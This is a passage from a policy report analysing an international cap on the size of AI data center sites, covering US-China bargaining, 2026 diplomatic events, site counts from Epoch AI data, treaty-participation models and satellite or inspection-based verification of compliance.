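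The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits megawatts or computing power. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 has about 1,200. A site that filled a 1,100 MW limit with the chips Horinger uses now would have about 520,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 already has at lower power. A freeze in megawatts would preserve some of the American lead, because American companies have better chips. It would also stop China from making up for weaker chips by using more electricity at any one site. The United States would therefore probably prefer a limit in megawatts, and China one in H100-equivalents.

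Equal limits on new building preserve the gap between the largest American and Chinese sites. If neither country could build anything more, the ratio between them would stay at 14 to 1. If each country could add 500,000 H100-equivalents to its largest site, the United States would still be ahead by just over a million, though the ratio would fall to less than 3 to 1. Both rules sound fair, but China would probably object to the first.

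A country can object to a deal that leaves it with the smaller number, even when it has other advantages. In 1972 the SALT I agreement froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, which left the Soviet Union with more. The United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, but when Congress approved the agreement, it still asked that no future treaty leave the country with smaller numbers.

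A facility cap limits only individual sites, so under a rollback American companies could move their excess chips elsewhere and keep most of the country's lead. This should make a rollback easier for the US government to accept, but it also means the cap would do less to slow AI development.

### Keeping the lead or trading it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make perhaps the best case for keeping democracies ahead in AI. They argue that the countries hosting AI infrastructure will influence who controls the technology, which values it reflects and how people use it. An authoritarian government with the lead could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. It would also be more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic accident.

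The point about accidents matters most for a cap because it means the lead is itself a safety measure. A country two years ahead of its rival can spend a year on testing and still be ahead, but a country two months ahead can't. So someone who is very worried about losing control of AI could still oppose a cap that let China catch up.

This argument supports a national lead in computing capacity, but it has little bearing on how large any one site should be. It also depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, when it could equally use it to get further ahead. American companies had serious failures of their own in 2026.

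A country can also use its lead as a bargaining chip. In 1921 the United States was building a large number of warships. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, finished and unfinished, if Britain and Japan also accepted cuts. The resulting Washington Naval Treaty limited American, British and Japanese capital ships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The United States gave up a prospective lead over Britain in exchange for binding limits on both rivals.

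The same treaty locked in an American lead over Japan. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. It gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and left at the end of 1936. So a rival may accept a fixed inferior position for a while, but it will want something in return. AI campuses differ from the warships Hughes gave up in one important way: private companies are eager to pay for campuses and expect to profit from them, whereas Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

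China's most obvious request would be for chips. The United States could relax export controls for sites that stayed under the cap and admitted inspectors. If Washington treats the controls as negotiable, however, its allies have less reason to enforce their own, and chip companies have more reason to keep their Chinese customers waiting. Relaxing the controls would also give China the chips it needs to build up to the cap.

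Whether Washington should bargain with its lead soon depends on whether that lead is growing or shrinking, and the evidence conflicts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place among countries competing to host data centers. The forecasts for Huawei, however, suggest the American lead in chips will last several years. A government that believed those forecasts could reasonably expect to have more to offer in 2028 than now, so it would be in no hurry to make a deal.

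### The record of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei, who leads one of the biggest AI companies, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in response to faster progress and a recent security incident. He proposed three steps: having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democracies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

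Trump rejected the idea the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails might be needed but said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Grieco's formula would predict his refusal, because he thought that slowing down had little benefit and that relative position mattered a lot.

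Other American politicians weighed the two concerns differently. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted safety measures but also feared losing the country's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow the pace of development. Another administration might therefore respond differently.

In this episode, the heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace and the president said no. That also counts against the simplest version of the national champion argument, in which a government refuses limits because its companies tell it to. But the company heads did not ask for smaller campuses. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting model training and could preserve the American lead, and none of his three steps would limit computing capacity. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that the companies could slow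 down on their own if they wanted to.

Amodei is doubtful about a deal with China. He concedes that a verifiable limit binding both countries may not be achievable, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

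During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would almost certainly consider an international facility cap to be global governance.

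Some American groups had hoped for more from the dialogue. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the two countries to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in Washington, recommended using the talks to prepare verification measures. It cited a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Such preparation would also help with a facility cap, even if neither government wanted one yet.

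On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Basu describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but TechSpot found no stated penalty for breaking it. The accord does not limit computing capacity, and Trump used the occasion to promote more data centers.

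Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described a widening scandal over advanced American chips reaching China and divisions in Trump's cabinet about how to respond. The US government tightened its chip export rules days before the summit. The summit's formula for AI was "minimum guardrails", which falls far short of a cap on facility size.

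Two broader initiatives that month also did not address capacity. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could in principle include a facility cap, but his appeal was much more general.

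Of these measures, only the export rules limit computing capacity, and they limit only China's. The United States has so far given up some chip sales to restrict China, but it has not limited its own campuses. Beijing has little reason to see the export rules as a step toward a mutual cap. The rules could even make a cap harder to agree, if Chinese leaders concluded that Washington wanted limits only for other countries.

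### Countries that want to host large sites

A cap would also disrupt plans in countries other than the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates and the United States rank highest in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of where data centers are most profitable, largely because big projects there start operating sooner. In 2025 the Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. A 1,100 MW limit on facility power alone would require splitting the campus into at least five sites.

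Gulf governments want such campuses partly for income after oil and partly for influence, since other governments would find it hard to ignore a country that hosts a large share of the world's computing capacity. Australia and France also have plans for gigawatt-scale sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these sites at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier, so a cap at the size of today's largest campus would restrict these countries less than it would restrict the Emirates.

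A cap could also bring host countries business. If American companies could not expand their largest campuses, they would need more sites, and countries with spare electricity and fast permits would be well placed to offer them. The United Arab Emirates might accept a limit on the size of each site if it expected to host several more sites.

The United States and China are both courting these countries. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, recommended expanding American computing capacity overseas to draw "swing states" closer to the United States. Hsiao reports that Xi promoted a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies at a BRICS summit in New Delhi in September. Either power would find it awkward to ask a country it was courting to give up its largest project, and a rival that had not signed the cap could offer to build it.

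## How many sites, owners and states a cap would bind

Only a few companies own giant AI sites, and even fewer countries host them. That should make a facility cap easier to negotiate than a climate treaty, which needs nearly every country to take part. But the number of companies and countries bound by a cap depends on the size limit states choose, and under any fixed limit that number rises as AI campuses grow.

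### The count

The table shows how many sites would exceed each of three caps, how many companies own the chips in those sites, and how many countries host them. All the figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates. Those for the two higher caps come from a September copy of its dataset, republished by Globaia (2026), and are corrected with figures Epoch AI published by the end of November. Those for the lowest cap start from Epoch AI's June list and add later changes.

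| Cap (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 sites, 6 owners, 1 country | about 36 sites, 10 owners, 4 countries | about 44 sites, 11 owners, 5 countries |
| 500,000 | none | 7 to 9 sites, 6 owners, 2 countries | 17 or 18 sites, 7 owners, 3 countries |
| 1,000,000 | none | 2 sites, 2 owners, 1 country | 10 sites, 6 owners, 2 countries |

A site counts once Epoch AI expects enough of its buildings to be running to exceed the cap. The owner counts leave out a few sites whose chip owner is undisclosed.

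Seven sites are already above 500,000. Six are American: Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma. The other is Nusajaya in Malaysia, run by the data center company DayOne. Two more American sites may reach about 510,000 each by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects its estimates for such sites to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, so each has close to an even chance of being above 500,000.

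The projections for 2028 have already changed a lot. Epoch AI's June figures put 13 sites above 500,000 at the start of that year. The total has since risen to 17 or 18 because of revised estimates for sites already on the June list. Epoch AI roughly doubled its estimates for three Google sites, for example. It has also lowered some figures, and in October it cut its figure for the planned size of a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

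The counts also depend on projected dates. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, to reach 2 million on January 1, 2028, so any delay would remove the United Arab Emirates from both of the higher rows. Four OpenAI campuses count as zero in 2028 because Epoch AI gives only a completion date for them, at the end of that year, though some of their buildings will probably open earlier.

### What the count misses

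Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the dataset covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's researchers look for the biggest sites first, so most of the missing sites are probably small. This makes the 100,000 row the least reliable.

That row will also get less reliable as chips improve. By the ratios in Globaia's copy of the data, a site needs a little over 80 MW of IT power to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with Nvidia's B200 chips, but only about 40 MW with the newer Rubin chips. Epoch AI generally lists American sites only if they will have roughly 100 MW or more when finished. By 2028 many sites could exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents with too little power to make its list, so 44 is probably a serious undercount.

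The gaps are largest for China. Only three of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to how much China is building. China appears in the table only because Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger campus to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December. In June, China's place depended on an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, but Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for that site from 130,000 to 32,000. In November it also cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000. China therefore seems to be close to the lowest line, and no public evidence shows a Chinese site near 500,000.

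The lowest cap could bind additional host countries in Europe. The European Union is creating 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes plans for five larger clusters, which would be about four times that size, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

### Fixed and rising caps

A fixed cap of 500,000 would have bound nobody at the end of 2025, but it would bind the owners of 17 or 18 sites at the end of 2027. States can keep the number of affected sites small only by raising the cap over time.

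Suppose the cap were always half the size of the largest site. At the end of 2025 it would have been about 240,000, and five sites would have exceeded it. At the end of 2026 it would be about 740,000, again with five sites above it, and at the start of 2028 it would be about 2.1 million, with three sites above it. All of these sites are in the United States. To keep binding a handful of sites this way, a treaty would have to allow sites nine times as large after two years.

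A site can outgrow a proposed cap while states are still discussing it. In late November, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power from 946 to 1,246 MW. A cap of 1,100 MW, which every operating site met at the start of the month, would now force Colossus 2 to shrink.

The number of countries hosting large sites should grow by much less than the number of sites. Between the end of 2025 and the start of 2028, the number of sites above 100,000 should rise from 11 to about 44, while the number of countries hosting them should rise from one to five. At a threshold of 500,000, the United States would host all but two of the sites in 2028. Even a strict cap would therefore bind few governments directly, though it would bind many more campuses.

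### What counts as one site

These numbers also depend on where one site ends and another begins. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one site if they share a chip owner or an operator, whether or not the buildings are networked. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km apart.

Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's planned expansion next to it share a street address in Texas, but Epoch AI lists them separately because Oracle owns the chips in one and Microsoft will own those in the other. Together they should have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If a treaty also separated facilities by chip owner, a company could get under the cap by selling the chips in half its buildings to another owner.

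A treaty could instead count every chip within 10 km, whoever owned it, but neighboring companies would then have to share one allowance. Meta's Prometheus is in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, where Amazon and Microsoft also have data centers. If the three together exceeded the cap, it isn't obvious which would have to shrink.

"Owner" is also ambiguous. In Epoch AI's data, it means the company that owns the chips, even if that company doesn't own the building or use the chips. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. OpenAI uses Stargate Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, and will use Stargate UAE, where the owner is probably the Emirati company G42. A cap on chip owners would not legally bind OpenAI at either site, but it would limit how much capacity OpenAI could rent there.

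### Why numbers matter

Large groups are bad at pursuing a shared interest, as Olson argued, and this applies to states as well as companies. The political scientist Kenneth Oye gave three reasons in his edited volume *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986). With more states, it takes more effort to find terms that suit everyone, it is more likely that one of them will cheat or lose control of its own companies, and it is harder to punish a cheater.

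Punishing cheaters is probably the most serious problem for a facility cap. If only the United States and China signed, each could threaten to resume building if the other did. If ten states signed and one cheated, a state that resumed building in response would also endanger the eight others that had kept the deal. Each complying state would rather leave the punishment to another. As remedies, Oye suggested creating institutions to monitor behavior and breaking a large negotiation into smaller ones.

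The economist Scott Barrett reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). There is no world government to force states to keep a treaty, so he asked how many would stay in it out of self-interest. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simple version of his model, all countries are identical. Every unit of restraint by any country gives each of them a benefit b. A country that restrains itself by q units pays a cost of cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. An outsider considers only its own benefit and chooses b/c units. Each of n members considers the benefit to all members and chooses nb/c. If a member leaves, the others restrain themselves a little less. The gain from staying is then

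gain from staying = (b²/2c) × (n − 1) × (3 − n)

A country's net gain from staying in the agreement is positive in a group of two, zero in a group of three and negative in any larger group, so at most three countries stay in. In units of b²/c, a country that left a group of ten would lose 18 in benefits but save 49.5 in costs. Barrett found that larger agreements could hold under other assumptions, but mostly when the gains from cooperation were small.

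AI differs from this model in two ways. First, countries are far from identical. One hosts nearly all the largest sites, so a few members could achieve most of what a worldwide cap would. Second, members can punish outsiders without abandoning their own restraint. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The equivalent for a facility cap would be refusing to sell AI chips to states that stayed out, and few states can make competitive chips themselves.

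### The chance that everyone agrees

Suppose each party has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them agree is then 64 percent with two parties and 17 percent with eight. The growth from two to three countries hosting a site above 500,000 would lower the chance from 64 to 51 percent.

But governments don't decide independently. If Washington and Beijing both signed, many others would probably follow, because they depend on one or both for chips, investment or security. If the other six governments always signed once those two had, the chance of full agreement would be 64 percent rather than 17. An alarming AI accident could also raise every government's willingness at once.

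One state's decision to sign can also make others less willing to, because the more states sign, the more a state that stays out can gain by offering land and power to companies that want to build above the cap. The last state may demand a lot in return for signing. Parties can respond by changing the terms or paying holdouts to sign, so the 80 percent is not really fixed either.

A treaty can also take effect before every party has ratified it. If six of the eight parties were enough, the chance of getting at least six would be 80 percent, even if each decided independently. The Montreal Protocol took effect once 11 parties responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by all 44 states on a list and still has not taken effect.

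A threshold based only on computing capacity would be a poor way to decide when a facility cap takes effect, since the United States could meet it alone. It might be better for the cap to take effect once the United States, China and a certain number of other host states have ratified it.

### Who signs and who complies

Companies would have to do most of the work of complying with a treaty between states. The six known owners of sites above 500,000 are all American, so a single government can regulate all of them, and they have no vote on a treaty. A seventh American company building a site that size would hardly change international negotiations.

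The number of sites matters more in domestic politics. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The American sites projected to exceed 500,000 at the start of 2028 are in ten or eleven states, which have 20 or 22 senators. Growth gives more senators a reason to protect a local campus, though not all of them would vote to do so.

Counting host countries can also understate how many states need to sign. Only the United States hosts a site above a million today, so in principle it could impose that cap without a treaty. But American politicians who worry about China would almost certainly want a Chinese promise in return. China would not have to shrink any sites now, but it would give up the right to build larger ones later.

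### Whether other states have to join

States with no large sites could become hosts quite quickly. In Malaysia, the Nusajaya site had about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and reached an estimated 584,000 in October 2026. In Portugal, a campus at Sines had about 32,000 in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected in its June list that it would have 470,000 by the end of September 2027. A treaty that bound only the states hosting large sites in 2024 would have left out Malaysia, which now has one of the world's seven largest known sites.

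Companies would have less reason to move abroad than this speed suggests. A cap on total emissions or computing forces a company either to do less or to move abroad, but a facility cap also lets it split the campus into smaller sites at home. The companies most tempted to move would be those that want one enormous site, for example to train a single model. There are probably few of them, but they are the ones a cap is mainly meant to stop.

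Signatories could limit these companies without persuading every possible host to join. They could apply the cap to their own companies wherever they build, and the United States could allow exports of Nvidia's chips only to sites below the limit. A new host would then need chips from a supplier outside the agreement for a larger site. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, took a similar approach by agreeing on common conditions for nuclear exports.

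The states that matter here are those that make chips or chipmaking equipment, whether or not they host a large campus. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands makes essential machinery. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, which claims it as a province, but its chipmakers already have to follow many American export rules.

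Any such arrangement would have to include China, which could otherwise supply oversized campuses to countries that had not signed. Huawei makes too few chips for now to fill many foreign campuses, but the large H200 exports that CFR warns about could enable China to build AI data centers around the world.

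## How far large sites can be seen and checked from outside

Before signing a facility cap, the United States and China would each want to know that they could catch the other breaking it. The growth of AI campuses makes this easier. A gigawatt campus covers a lot of land, takes at least a year to build and gives off a lot of heat, so outsiders can usually find it and estimate its size reasonably well.

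### Why states want to be able to check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares a deal that nobody can check to the prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both kept the deal, but each would do better still by cheating while the other complies. If neither can detect cheating, each expects it from the other, so they never make the deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state that held back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

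Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a state gains G if it exceeds the cap unnoticed, and loses L if others catch it and resume building. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay on average if

p > G/(G + L)

If a country would lose as much from being caught breaking the cap as it would gain from breaking it undetected, the chance of detection has to be above one half to deter it. That threshold falls to one in five if the loss is four times the gain.

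Some arms treaties have relied entirely on what each side could observe for itself. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because, as Harack and colleagues note, the parties thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Later treaties included inspections, but the US secretary of state, George Shultz, still told the Senate in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He thought the treaty under discussion, a ban on a class of missiles, could be checked well enough.

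### Why size helps

Epoch AI used satellite images to measure three American campuses: Colossus 1 covers 0.39 square kilometers, Stargate Abilene 3.5 and Meta's Hyperion 11. Building Abilene takes a few thousand workers about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At the sites in Epoch AI's first dataset, reaching 1 GW of facility power takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. A rival would therefore have at least a year to notice an oversized campus and object before it was running.

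Outsiders have already used aerial photographs to catch a company exceeding a limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Colossus 1's owner had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographers hired a plane, which would be difficult over a rival country's territory, but satellite images can also show turbines clearly enough to count.

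Images also help check what companies say. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the steelwork was not nearly complete until around August.

### From a satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, existing databases or social media. Sometimes these give only a vague location. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

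A data center can look like a warehouse or factory, so analysts look for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation all on the same site. Free low-resolution satellite images can show when the land was cleared and the roofs went up. Counting the fans on the cooling equipment takes commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less. Local permits provide some of the missing information. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity.

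The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing hardware, such as lighting. An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

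If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 figure covers computing equipment other than the AI servers. Where possible, several estimates are compared. The six for Stargate Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and 147 MW was chosen.

Epoch AI's cooling model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity. In the other cases, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure. These checks probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. Judging from product specifications, it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

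Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they realized was far too much for a building of that size. Under a 1 GW cap, a less careful analyst might have reported a serious breach.

### How far over a one-gigawatt cap a site must be

Suppose a treaty limits each site to 1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If that is right and errors are equally likely in either direction, about 10 percent of estimates are more than 1.4 times too high. Outsiders would then need an estimate of 1.4 GW to be 90 percent confident of a breach, or about 1.54 GW to be 95 percent confident if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

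The site may have to be even larger, because the estimate could be too low. In the table, the middle column treats the size on the left as the outsiders' estimate, and the right-hand column treats it as the site's actual size.

| Size | Chance of a real breach, if this is the estimate | Chance that outsiders estimate at least 1.4 GW, if this is the true size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GW | 50% | 10% |
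| 1.2 GW | 76% | 28% |
| 1.4 GW | 90% | 50% |
| 1.7 GW | 98% | 77% |
| 2.0 GW | more than 99% | 91% |

A site has to be almost twice the legal size before outsiders are likely to be confident that it exceeds the limit. Epoch AI's early November figure of 1,037 MW would give New Carlisle about a 55 percent chance of being over the limit, which is too low to support an accusation. Fairwater Wisconsin would clearly breach the limit at its planned 2,263 MW.

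A cap would also create more borderline cases, because companies would have reason to build right up to it. If 20 sites each had exactly 1 GW, outsiders would on average estimate two of them at more than 1.4 GW, and might wrongly accuse their owners of exceeding the cap.

The parties could treat an outside estimate as grounds for an inspection rather than as proof. If any estimate above 1 GW led to an inspection, a 1.4 GW site would have a 90 percent chance of being inspected. About half of the sites exactly at the 1 GW limit would be inspected too, but that would be a small burden on their owners.

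Small breaches also matter less. A company gains much more from a 2 GW site than from a 1.2 GW site, and outsiders are over three times as likely to be confident about the larger one. This is probably good enough for a cap meant to stop campuses doubling in size every year or so, but it would not be enough for one meant to preserve a narrow lead.

Larger sites are easier to find, but their power use is no easier to measure. The error in Epoch AI's estimates grows in proportion to the size of the site. Under a 2 GW cap, outsiders would need an estimate of 2.8 GW to be 90 percent confident that a site exceeded the cap.

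### What images can't show

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. Analysts have to infer the chips from what the owner is likely to have bought, which adds to the error in their estimates. Cottier and Bye's high estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger campus is about four times their low estimate. An owner can also replace chips with faster ones without changing the building's exterior, as long as the power and cooling stay the same.

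A cap in megawatts would therefore be much easier to check from outside than one in H100-equivalents. It would also suit the United States better, so China could reasonably suspect that the verification argument, though correct, was self-serving.

Images also reveal very little about what the chips are doing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that thermal images might help show whether a site is running, and a satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 meters. But thermal images would not show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Enforcing a facility cap doesn't require knowing which, and this is one of its advantages over a limit on training.

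Images can't show whether one operator is using several sites together, so they wouldn't reveal that a company was training one model across five sites while keeping each under the cap. Rental deals between AI companies and data center owners are often secret too, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's coverage is also uneven. It is thinnest for China and for sites below about 100 MW, which are harder to find. Epoch AI has roughly tripled its coverage of the world's AI computing capacity from about 15 percent in November 2025, so a modest research group can improve coverage quickly. But China may remain hard to cover. American permits are often online, while regulations and the publication of permits vary a lot between countries. With public sources alone, China can check the United States far better than the United States can check China. American intelligence agencies presumably know more than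 Epoch AI does, but they may be unwilling to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

### Declarations, inspections and chip records

States could fill many of these gaps by cooperating. Usually the first step is for each party to declare its sites and the chips in them. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining work into checking that the declarations are accurate and that they are complete. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, including monitoring devices attached to chips, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

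Rules about AI models, data and code are far harder to verify than the size of a site. Harack and colleagues think that nobody could verify rules about the computations inside data centers today, but that five years of serious effort might make it possible. A facility cap could be verified without most of the technology this would require.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how inspection might work for American export controls. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the site's inventory and the numbers reported to the US government.

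The sample can be small, even at a huge site. If a fraction f of the chips is missing from the inventory, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the chips were unlisted, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time, whether the site had 10,000 chips or a million. The work of inspection therefore depends much more on the number of sites than on their size, so concentrating chips on a few giant campuses makes an inspector's job easier.

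Governments may still refuse to let inspectors in, because the openness that proves compliance can also expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The problem is milder for a facility cap, since inspectors need to see only the power supply and some chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much more extensive access, with American and Chinese inspectors reading messages and code from companies in the other country. This could support much more detailed rules than a cap on size, but it is hard to imagine the current US administration agreeing to it.

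Supply chain records are another check on the declarations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think monitoring production is feasible because so few companies are involved. Those companies' production and sales records should roughly match the chips that states declare. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. Huawei's records would be very important for checking China's chips, but only Beijing could make Huawei share them.

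### Whether a cap would favor less visible sites

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips more than data centers. They argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement is meant to control and come from a narrow supply chain. They also expect companies to get better at training one model across many sites, as Google already did with its Gemini models. Small sites would then matter too, and outsiders can't reliably find those.

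One objection to a facility cap is that large campuses are the easiest sites to check, and a cap would push companies to build smaller ones. The treaty would be simple to verify at first, but verification would get harder as computing gradually moved to the smaller sites.

The objection that a cap would push companies toward smaller, less visible sites is much weaker for a high cap than for a low one. Under a 1 GW limit, Microsoft could split Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2,263 MW into three sites of about 750 MW, each still among the most conspicuous industrial projects in its region. The limit would give the company no reason to build 50 MW sites instead, since it would need about 45 of them, each with its own land, permits and grid connection. The objection is stronger against a rollback to 50 MW, which would force companies to build at that size.

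Smaller sites also need not be secret. A site below the cap is legal, so its owner has little to lose by declaring it, and the treaty could require this. Similarly, the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on tracking chips and verifying their use, while small clusters remain legal. There would be more sites to check. One estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, many of them with no AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors a number near the top of that range, with more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

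Declarations are most convincing when outsiders can check whether they are complete. The 100 MW line mostly reflects how thoroughly Epoch AI has searched. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated search of satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis, and the search might do worse in unfamiliar countries.

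The reply gets weaker as chips improve, because a site with the same power can do more computing. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, 100 MW is enough for about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest site in the world had in early 2025. Better algorithms have the same effect. A treaty that required declarations only from sites near the cap would therefore miss more and more capacity that mattered.

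The threshold for declaring a site should therefore be far below the cap. States should find this fairly easy to accept, since declaring a site is much less of a burden than shrinking it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path* would each require licenses starting at a hundredth of the computing rate at which its ban begins. The same ratio under a 1 GW cap would mean declaring every site above 10 MW, which is about the smallest size that satellite searches can reliably find.

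## What local and national limits on data center building show

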